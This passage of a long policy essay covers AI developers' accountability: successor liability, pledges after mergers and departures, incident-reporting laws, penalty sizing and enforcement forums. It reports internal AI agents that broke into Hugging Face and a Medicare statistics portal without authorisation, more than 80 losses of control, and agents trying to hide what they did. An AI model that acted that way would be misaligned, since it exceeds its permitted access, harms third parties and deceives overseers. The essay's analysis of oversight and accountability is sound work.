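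### Departed wrongdoers and innocent newcomers

A company is still to blame for a reckless release after everyone who approved it has gone. People sometimes object that its blame should fade as the wrongdoers leave, but those individuals take only their own blame with them. In 2017, for example, Volkswagen pleaded guilty over its emissions cheating, even though the chief executive at the time of the cheating had already resigned.

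Diamantis cites research on organisations which found that new staff adapt to the existing rules and culture, so a company that replaces its people gradually tends to keep behaving in the same way. If a developer rewards whoever ships fastest, the next head of testing will be under the same pressure as the last. Replacing a large group at once may change more, mainly because it lets the company change its practices too. The change in practices should reduce the company's blame, rather than the change in staff. Otherwise a company could clear itself by dismissing a few people while keeping the bonus scheme that had encouraged them.

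The objection is stronger for a small developer whose founder made all the important decisions. If the founder leaves, the company loses much of the decision-making that caused the harm. It should still pay for the damage, but there may be little left in it to blame.

A second objection is that penalties fall on newcomers. In *Successor Identity*, Diamantis quotes the law professor John Coffee: "When the corporation catches a cold, someone else sneezes." A fine reduces the money available to shareholders and staff, some of whom may have arrived long after the offence.

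Shareholders have a weaker complaint than new employees about bearing the consequences of a company's past wrong. If shareholders knew about the wrong when they bought their shares, they probably paid less for them, and if they didn't, they accepted the risk of bad news along with the chance of good news. A new engineer who loses her bonus because of something the company did three years earlier received nothing to offset the loss.

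Even so, making the company pay compensation does not imply that she did anything wrong. If the company didn't pay, the loss would fall on the victim, who is just as innocent and never agreed to work there. That seems to be reason enough to require compensation, but it doesn't apply to fines, because no victim goes unpaid when a court reduces a fine. Courts could reasonably fine a reformed company less, put it under outside supervision, and recover bonuses from executives who have left.

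Diamantis goes further and would end the criminal liability of a successor that has removed the defect. He argues that this would encourage companies to reform when they reorganise. It would also weaken deterrence, since a company could profit from a crime, fix its procedures once caught and pay no fine. He replies that better procedures make employees who commit crimes more likely to be caught, but this deters them only if they fear being caught more than displeasing their managers.

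Some newcomers are less innocent because the wrong is still going on. Collins, in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, argues that members share in their organisation's wrong unless they use their role to signal that they disavow it. This standard is too demanding for a junior engineer in her first week, but much fairer for a new chief executive. A company that breaks a promise usually remains in breach until it keeps the promise or is released by the people it made the promise to, so a chief executive who discovers the breach and does nothing begins to break the promise herself.

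### When a buyer inherits liability

In American law, whether a buyer has to pay for a seller's past depends largely on the form of the deal:

| Deal | What happens to the companies | Who is liable for earlier wrongs |
|---|---|---|
| Buying all the shares | The company continues under a new owner | The company. Its new owner generally isn't |
| Merger | One company absorbs the other, or both become a new one | The company that results |
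| Buying the assets | The seller continues, perhaps with only cash | Normally the seller alone |
| Spin-off | One company becomes two | For civil claims, their agreement divides the liability, but cannot free the parent without the claimant's consent. For crimes, probably both |
| Hiring the staff and licensing the technology | Both companies continue | Each company for its own wrongs |

Under Delaware's company statute, all the debts, liabilities and duties of merging companies attach to the resulting company. As Diamantis recounts, an appeals court held in *United States v. Alamo Bank* (1989) that a company "cannot escape punishment by merging" with another. The rule is strict, and a buyer may be liable even for an offence that it looked for and failed to find. According to Hrle's *Successor liability and compliance programme*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar rule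 in *Carrefour France v. France*. It decided that fining a company for breaches of competition law by a business it had acquired did not violate the principle that penalties are personal.

Buying assets is safer for the buyer, but the buyer is still liable if it agreed to take on the debts or if the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors. In some states it is also liable if the sale was a disguised merger, or if the buyer is "merely a new hat for the seller". Delaware rejects the disguised-merger argument unless a company has abused the rules on asset sales.

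California adds an exception that resembles the "same function" test. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder. The company that made it had sold its factory, name and designs to a buyer and then dissolved. California's Supreme Court held the buyer liable because it had kept making the same ladders under the same name, and the injured man had nobody else to claim from. A company that bought a failed developer's chatbot and kept selling it might face a similar claim if the court treated a chatbot as a product.

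Companies plan around these rules. According to Diamantis, the asbestos manufacturer Manville put its other businesses into separate companies when it already faced mass claims. By one account, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen tried to spin off the Houston office that had shredded Enron's documents, so that prosecutors could charge only that office. The government refused. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson created a company to take over tens of thousands of claims that its talc had caused cancer, and put it into bankruptcy two days later. An appeals court threw out the bankruptcy in 2023 because the new company was not in financial distress.

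An AI developer could use the same method before an accident by running its most dangerous tests in a small subsidiary with few assets. Victims of an escaped agent might then recover only what the subsidiary had, though they could still sue the parent for its own negligence if it designed the test or ignored warnings. California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue towards its size threshold, which prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by keeping revenue in affiliates.

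These rules cover legal liabilities, which most safety commitments are not. A buyer could therefore take over every debt in a merger and still argue that it never took over a safety pledge. The moral tests are therefore more important for the four cases that follow.

### OpenAI's superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

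Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never received close to 20%.

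Nobody released OpenAI from this pledge when the leaders left. OpenAI made the pledge in its own name, had the same chief executive before and after, and had not changed its decision structure in any way that matters here. One of the leaders also complained as he left about not getting what was pledged, so it would be perverse to treat the resignations as ending the pledge.

Dissolving the team does not by itself break the pledge either. OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could keep the pledge by giving the computing power to other researchers working on the same problem. The "same function" test is useful here because it checks whether the work continued with the promised resources, whoever did it. OpenAI is not known to have published figures that would show this.

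The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still keep the pledge, and doing so would now take a much smaller share of its computing capacity. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that this capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 capacity, that is about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later. The wording may also cover capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the share larger. Providing the capacity late would not fully make up for the delay. Researchers joined the team in 2023 partly because of the pledge, and work on controlling advanced AI may be worth more before companies build it than after.

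If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI deserves blame for leaving the team short of computing power while presenting the pledge as a serious commitment, and the departures have not reduced that blame. Executives who later took charge of computing power didn't cause the original shortage, but they can still decide whether OpenAI makes up the shortfall.

### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI's change of form is harder to judge, because the nonprofit that made its earliest promises still exists but its relationship to the business has changed. The Florida Attorney General says that OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In March 2019 the nonprofit launched a for-profit company that capped investors' returns at a hundred times their investment. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove both the caps and the nonprofit's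 oversight. It then received a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank, half of it on condition that OpenAI lifted the caps by early 2026.

After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave its nonprofit in control. Its October 2025 restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns.

The nonprofit only changed its name, so it is the same legal person and cannot say that someone else made its promises. It also passes the structure test because the old board approved the new arrangement, most of the directors stayed, and the agreements with the two states preserved the power to appoint Group PBC's directors and the safety committee's authority to stop a release. Besides protecting safety, those terms connect the new structure to the old one, which makes it difficult for Group PBC to claim a fresh start.

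The result of the function test depends on how one describes OpenAI's function. OpenAI still develops AI and still says its mission is to benefit humanity. But under the caps on investors' returns, very large profits would eventually have gone to the nonprofit, whereas investors can now earn without limit. Someone who thinks OpenAI's purpose was to keep such profits for the public can fairly say that its purpose has changed.

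An attorney general represents the public's interest in a charity's assets, so the two states' agreement is the nearest thing to a release from OpenAI's 2015 promise. But the states did not declare that OpenAI had kept that promise, and they had no power to excuse OpenAI on behalf of donors or staff who had relied on what it told them personally.

Elon Musk claimed to be such a donor. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The defendants included the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, and a victory for Musk could have forced OpenAI to become a nonprofit again (Arab News, *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late*).

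On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. The jurors applied a three-year time limit and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

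OpenAI therefore won without having to show that it had kept its promise, so the verdict is not evidence either way on whether it did. Diamantis suggests that time limits for crimes partly reflect the idea that people change, but that doesn't fit here, since the Foundation, Altman and Brockman were all still there to be sued. Time limits for civil claims mostly exist because memories fade and defendants need to be able to plan. They end a claimant's right to a remedy, but someone can still think the defendant behaved badly.

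Florida has sued OpenAI Group PBC together with the older entities, partly over the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, before Group PBC existed in its current form. If Group PBC is an older company that converted to a new form, Delaware law treats it as the same legal person and it remains liable. If it was a new company, Florida has to show that Group PBC took over the liability in the restructuring, or rely on what Group PBC has done since. The moral position is clearer because Group PBC has the staff, models, name and customers. It should keep the promises that came with them and help repair the harm.

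### Inflection and Microsoft

Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft also paid Inflection a reported $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection carried on under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

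Microsoft did not buy Inflection's shares or buy its assets outright, so under the ordinary rules it did not inherit Inflection's liabilities. In September 2024, however, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that under competition law Microsoft had in effect acquired a business, because it had taken on Inflection's team and know-how. The authority still allowed the deal.

The tests give conflicting results. Most of the staff moved to Microsoft, and so did the work of building advanced models for consumers. The legal person and whatever remained of its decision structure did not move, so Inflection still has to keep its own promises. Many of them now have little to apply to, because several of the 2023 commitments cover only new models more powerful than any available at the time, and Inflection has stopped competing to build those.

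A company that gives up the means of keeping a promise is responsible for doing so. If a developer accepts payment for a deal that leaves it without enough staff to protect the weights of the models it kept, it still has to protect them. It cannot use the loss of staff as an excuse, because it agreed to the deal and took the money.

Microsoft had signed the same commitments, so the public lost less than it might have. A promise that only Inflection had made would have been more vulnerable. If Inflection had told Pi's users that it would never build a model designed to keep them talking, its former staff could still have used their knowledge to build one at Microsoft without either company breaking its word. It would be fair to criticise Suleyman if he had made the promise on Inflection's behalf, but the users would have no claim on Microsoft. Governments that want a commitment to survive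 such deals would have to ask for one that covers licensing a model or transferring the team.

### xAI and SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. By then xAI had signed the Seoul summit safety commitments, published a framework with a numerical limit on lying by its models, and promised to review changes to Grok's prompt and monitor its answers day and night.

If xAI remains a SpaceX subsidiary, it keeps its existing legal obligations, and SpaceX is generally not liable for xAI's earlier wrongs. If SpaceX absorbs xAI in a merger, SpaceX takes on those obligations and liabilities. No similar rule carries over the pledges.

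SpaceX would have a poor argument for dropping xAI's commitments on the grounds that another company made them. Musk controlled xAI when it made them and also controls SpaceX, so he would be disowning his own promises. Grok also does the same job for the same users. Musk signed the White House accord for xAI in September 2026, seven months after the acquisition, which suggests that he regarded xAI's commitments as continuing.

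Many of the staff have changed. Igor Babuschkin, who explained the first unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, left in August 2025. Staff turnover doesn't alter the company's promises, though it may leave fewer people there who remember why it made them. A change in the decision structure could do more damage. If the staff who could delay a release now report to managers whose main business is rockets, the written policy may stay the same while nobody has the authority to apply it. SpaceX would be to blame, because it decided how to organise the business after buying it.

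xAI began as Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported that it had given up that status by May 2024. It remained the same legal person throughout, so the register would show an unbroken history even though its legal duties had narrowed.

| | OpenAI's superalignment pledge | OpenAI's restructuring | Inflection | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same people? | The team's leaders left, Altman stayed | Mostly | Mostly not. They went to Microsoft | Musk stayed, others left |
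| Same decision structure? | Yes | Changed by the old board, so yes | Partly | Depends on who can now delay a release |
| Same function? | Yes for OpenAI. Unclear for the promised research | Same products, but no limit on investors' profits | No | Yes |
| Same legal person? | Yes | Yes for the Foundation. Depends for Group PBC on how OpenAI created it | Yes | Yes if it is a subsidiary, no if SpaceX absorbed it |
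| Who must keep the promises? | OpenAI, until July 2027 | The Foundation, and Group PBC for those about its models | Inflection. Microsoft has only its own | xAI, with SpaceX responsible for letting it do so |
| Who must repair earlier harm? | OpenAI, to those who relied on the pledge | The entities that caused it, and morally Group PBC too | Inflection | xAI, or SpaceX after a full merger |
| Who is to blame for earlier wrongs? | OpenAI, if it withheld the computing power | The Foundation and whichever subsidiaries took part | Inflection and any staff involved, wherever they now work | xAI and any managers involved, including Musk |

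## Who can call a developer to account, and with what penalties

A duty that outlasts a merger or a founder's departure still needs somebody to enforce it. In Bovens's terms, it needs a forum that can question the developer, judge its conduct and impose consequences. Most forums are better at some of these steps than at others:

| Forum | How it finds out what happened | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
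| Regulator or attorney general | Compulsory reports and subpoenas | In the United States, usually only what a court or a settlement allows. The European Commission can impose fines itself |
| Court | Documents and testimony that the parties have to hand over | Compensation, penalties and injunctions |
| Legislature | Hearings, and summonses within its own country | New laws and bad publicity |
| Outside auditor | Whatever access the developer or the law gives it | Nothing directly, apart from an unfavourable report |

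Any of these bodies may need staff to speak out before it learns that there is something to ask about. Those staff are not themselves a forum, since they can't judge or penalise their employer.

### What developers have to report

Regulators can ask better questions if developers must tell them about accidents. California's SB 53, which also makes large developers follow their own frameworks, contains such a duty. So do New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act:

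| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Penalties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same large developers | Companies that offer a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
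| What they must report | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
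| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Reporting since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Anthropic supported SB 53. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company said that the state's expert group had recommended trusting developers but verifying what they do, and that SB 53 pursues this through disclosure rather than technical rules.

There may be little to verify, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It has to be one of the following:

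- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the last of these could cover it. OpenAI's agents did try to hide what they were doing, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But their behaviour would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. A developer could therefore reasonably conclude that it need not report an incident that later led to several official investigations. This is a serious weakness, because regulators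 often learn about a danger from near misses, before anyone dies.

The EU's AI Act may not cover an agent that escapes from an internal test, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary EU code that calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

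The public may not see the incident reports that developers send to California's emergency services office under SB 53. The office does not have to release them and will publish only an anonymised annual summary. No penalty under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models had become public by the end of November 2026, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

### How large a penalty has to be

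A company that expects to escape punishment some of the time will not be deterred by a penalty equal to the harm. Economists since Gary Becker, in "Crime and Punishment" (1968), have corrected for this by dividing the harm by the chance of being caught:

*penalty = harm ÷ probability of being caught*

Suppose a developer can spend $3 million to isolate a test properly, and skipping this precaution creates a 10% chance of an accident that costs other people $50 million. The expected harm is $5 million, so the precaution is worth its price. But if only one accident in four is traced to the developer, and it then pays exactly $50 million, its expected cost of skipping the precaution is 10% × 25% × $50 million, or $1.25 million, and it saves money by taking the risk. Dividing the $50 million harm by the 25% chance of being traced gives a penalty of $200 million, which raises the developer's expected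 cost to $5 million and makes the precaution cheaper.

If a developer has a one-in-four chance of being caught and faces no other penalty, a single maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53 gives it an expected cost of $250,000. At those odds, $1 million is the right penalty for a harm of $250,000.

The cap is even smaller relative to a large developer's income. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly $70 billion, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $2.1 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

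The EU could not impose that much yet, however, because it calculates the fine on turnover in the previous financial year. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue was just over $20 billion at the end of 2025. A fine in 2026 could therefore hardly exceed $600 million, and would probably be lower because revenue grew throughout 2025. When a company grows this fast, a fine based on last year's turnover is a much smaller share of its current revenue than of last year's.

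SB 53's cap applies to each violation, and a developer may also have to pay under other laws. The number of violations can matter more than the cap on each one. California's Unfair Competition Law allows at most $2,500 per violation, but in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted a very large number of violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. If California wins against OpenAI, the size of the penalty may depend on how the judge counts statements about safety.

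Nobody knows how likely a developer is to be caught. California says OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control. If public disclosure were the only way to be caught, the chance would be about one in three, and penalties would need to be about three times the harm to deter developers. This estimate is crude because many of the 80 may have harmed nobody and OpenAI may have missed others.

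Penalties also affect how likely incidents are to be detected. OpenAI has found some incidents by searching its own old records. If each discovery brought a fine based on the harm, the company would have less reason to look. A sensible law would therefore fine a developer much less for an incident it reports promptly than for one it hides.

For the worst accidents, the formula gives penalties that no company could pay. A $20 billion harm with a one-in-ten chance of detection requires a $200 billion penalty. The law professor John Coffee called this problem the "deterrence trap". Once a fine exceeds everything a company owns, raising it further does not deter the company more, and the state has to prevent the accident in some other way.

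### What the American inquiries have obtained

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but would not say more, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). On 15 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An unnamed source also said the FTC planned to seek testimony from top executives.

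The FTC is well placed to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to get an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. His two roles may conflict, though this doesn't show that he will go easy on the companies.

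California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, and says the company responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing the investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will keep sharing information.

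The state's account is one-sided and needs some qualification because, according to its own complaint, OpenAI itself gave the California Attorney General the total of more than 80 losses of control. That total is probably the most important fact that any of the inquiries has produced. Investigators also need to know what happened each time, who learned of it and what they decided, and California says OpenAI has refused to provide such detail. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over relevant documents and to punish the company if it refuses. The state has also sued up to 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that makes it easier to add people or companies later.

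Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company for withholding documents or refusing to give it access to a model, even if it never proves that the model was unsafe.

Several other inquiries have produced little that the public can see:

| Inquiry | Publicly known result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley | Opened in September. No documents or testimony known to have come from it |
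| Alabama | Announced on 24 August. No findings known |
| Montana | Announced. No findings known |
| Florida | No separate findings known, but the state cites the break-in in its existing suit against OpenAI and Altman |

A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Congress to ask for regulation, according to the California Department of Justice. Nguyen and colleagues also count the coalition among the inquiries into OpenAI, although asking for regulation is different from investigating the company. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users.

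### The Medicare breach and the Australian hearing

The Australian government learned it had something to investigate only when OpenAI told it. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

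Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first noticed the email almost 36 hours later. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach.

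OpenAI was responsible for at least 29 days of delay after it knew of the breach, and the government for most of the next nine. The government's delay suggests that a reporting duty works only if someone competent is ready to handle the report, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI's delay, especially since OpenAI could have telephoned.

An Australian parliamentary inquiry asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. An Australian parliamentary committee has no practical way to force someone in California to attend.

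Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify anyone affected immediately, even if it had only partial information. He also said the company was checking its agents' activity back to November 2025 and would support laws making reporting compulsory.

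The hearing produced an explanation, an apology and some promises that outsiders can check. It could not impose a penalty, and OpenAI has paid none. The most detailed evidence came later, on 23 November, when a minister released the emails at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Parliament therefore learned about the company's conduct and also the government's, which a lawsuit against OpenAI might never have revealed.

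The government has set up a task force, and Information Age expects the breach to strengthen the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Legislation may be a more lasting consequence, because it can change what every developer has to do after an accident.

### Why an auditor's report is not enough

An outside auditor may see more of a developer than any parliament does, but the developer usually chooses the auditor and sets the limits of the audit. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d’Avila Garcez, 2026) argues that outside advisers have often failed to change companies from within. The advisers then took their concerns to the public, which made employees even less willing to work with them. Percy and d’Avila Garcez would put more weight on licensing suppliers, certifying models, independent safety bodies and incident reporting.

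Financial auditors have more influence than AI evaluators because other people must act on their findings. If an auditor refuses to approve a listed company's accounts, its lenders may demand repayment and a stock exchange may suspend its shares. Nothing comparable happens if an evaluator reports that an AI developer's monitoring is poor. The White House accord requires an outside assessment but sets no penalty for a poor result.

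California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit either. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that another state law, signed in September 2026, does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. It is hard to see why California should require independent audits of these chatbots but not of agents that can break into other companies' servers.

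### The three dismissed researchers

Auditors also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had needed that access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request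 to remove it.

OpenAI says that all three fired employees broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The company has not published the specific violations. METR declined to comment.

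The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Wang's account partly supports OpenAI, because reading an executive's email has nothing to do with METR. The company may also have legal reasons for not describing what its former staff did. But if two employees learned only verbally and vaguely what they had done wrong, they can't answer the charge, and other staff can't learn where the limits are.

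The dismissals may discourage staff from speaking even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who doesn't know why a colleague lost his job after working with METR has a reason to avoid METR. The three published a letter on 8 October asking OpenAI to keep its promise on outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and continue open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but thezvi points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. The letter also requests clear written rules on talking to outsiders, which thezvi regards as an early test of whether OpenAI meant it.

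OpenAI's history adds to the suspicion. In 2024, journalists revealed that the company had threatened to take away departing employees' shares if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise it. Altman apologised, and the company dropped the practice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former researcher, says OpenAI fired him that year on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. These episodes justify checking OpenAI's account carefully, but they aren't evidence about what happened in October.

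SB 53 began largely as a whistleblower bill (Bennett, 2025, *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*). The final law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.

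METR is not on that list. If OpenAI fired Korbak only for what he told METR, this part of SB 53 probably wouldn't help him, though it might if he had also warned his managers about a catastrophic danger. He would have to show that the warning contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. A legislature that wants developers to rely on outside evaluators could also protect what staff tell those evaluators, perhaps with an exception for trade secrets unrelated to safety.

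### What each penalty does to the company

A company's owners bear the cost of a fine, and one of OpenAI's owners is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If the Foundation still held the 26% of Group PBC that it had at the restructuring, it would in effect bear almost $550 million of a $2.1 billion fine. It would then have less to spend on its charitable work, while a manager who had approved a careless test might lose nothing.

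Large fines don't always alarm shareholders. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. Its share price rose the day the news came out, presumably because investors had expected worse. A fine is more likely to change decisions if the company recovers bonuses from the executives responsible.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, affects the company's plans more directly. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. Delay can put a developer behind its competitors, so its managers would have a strong reason to satisfy the judge. An injunction could also hurt customers, hold up useful safety research and help less careful competitors. The order has to be specific,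 such as a ban on running hacking tests on machines connected to the internet, because a judge can't enforce an instruction to be careful.

A monitor is an outsider who checks over several years that a company is doing what it promised a court or prosecutor. This makes it harder for the company to pay a fine and then carry on as before. Florida's attorney general has proposed a law that would combine monitors with heavy fines and payments to victims when chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. But the public may not learn what a monitor finds. After the bank HSBC admitted failures in its anti-money-laundering controls in 2012, a monitor reported on its progress to prosecutors. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that one of the reports should stay secret.

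A monitor overseeing an AI developer would need engineers who understand the models and the authority to read internal messages. The monitor could also check whether staff feel able to report problems, which outsiders cannot learn from a published policy.

Courts and regulators can also require a company to change who makes its decisions. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC required an independent privacy committee on its board and regular certifications by its chief executive. Four years later the FTC accused the company of not fully complying, which the company disputed. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI already had an independent safety committee with the power to stop a release, so adding another committee would probably achieve little. It would be more useful to give the existing one its own staff and require managers to report every loss of control to it within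 a day or two.

In one of the toughest remedies of recent years, the Federal Reserve barred the American bank Wells Fargo in 2018 from growing until it had improved its board's oversight and its control of risk. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and regulators had already fined the bank $185 million in 2016. The limit on growth lasted until 2025.

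A similar order for an AI developer might limit the computing power it could use for training, or its internal use of new models, until an independent body accepted that its containment worked. This would restrict something executives care about, and they could end the restriction only by fixing the problem. It would also require officials who can tell good containment from bad, a judgement that can take years, as it did in Wells Fargo's seven-year case. No American agency has the kind of power over AI developers that the Federal Reserve has over banks, so for now such a limit would have to come from a court order or a settlement.
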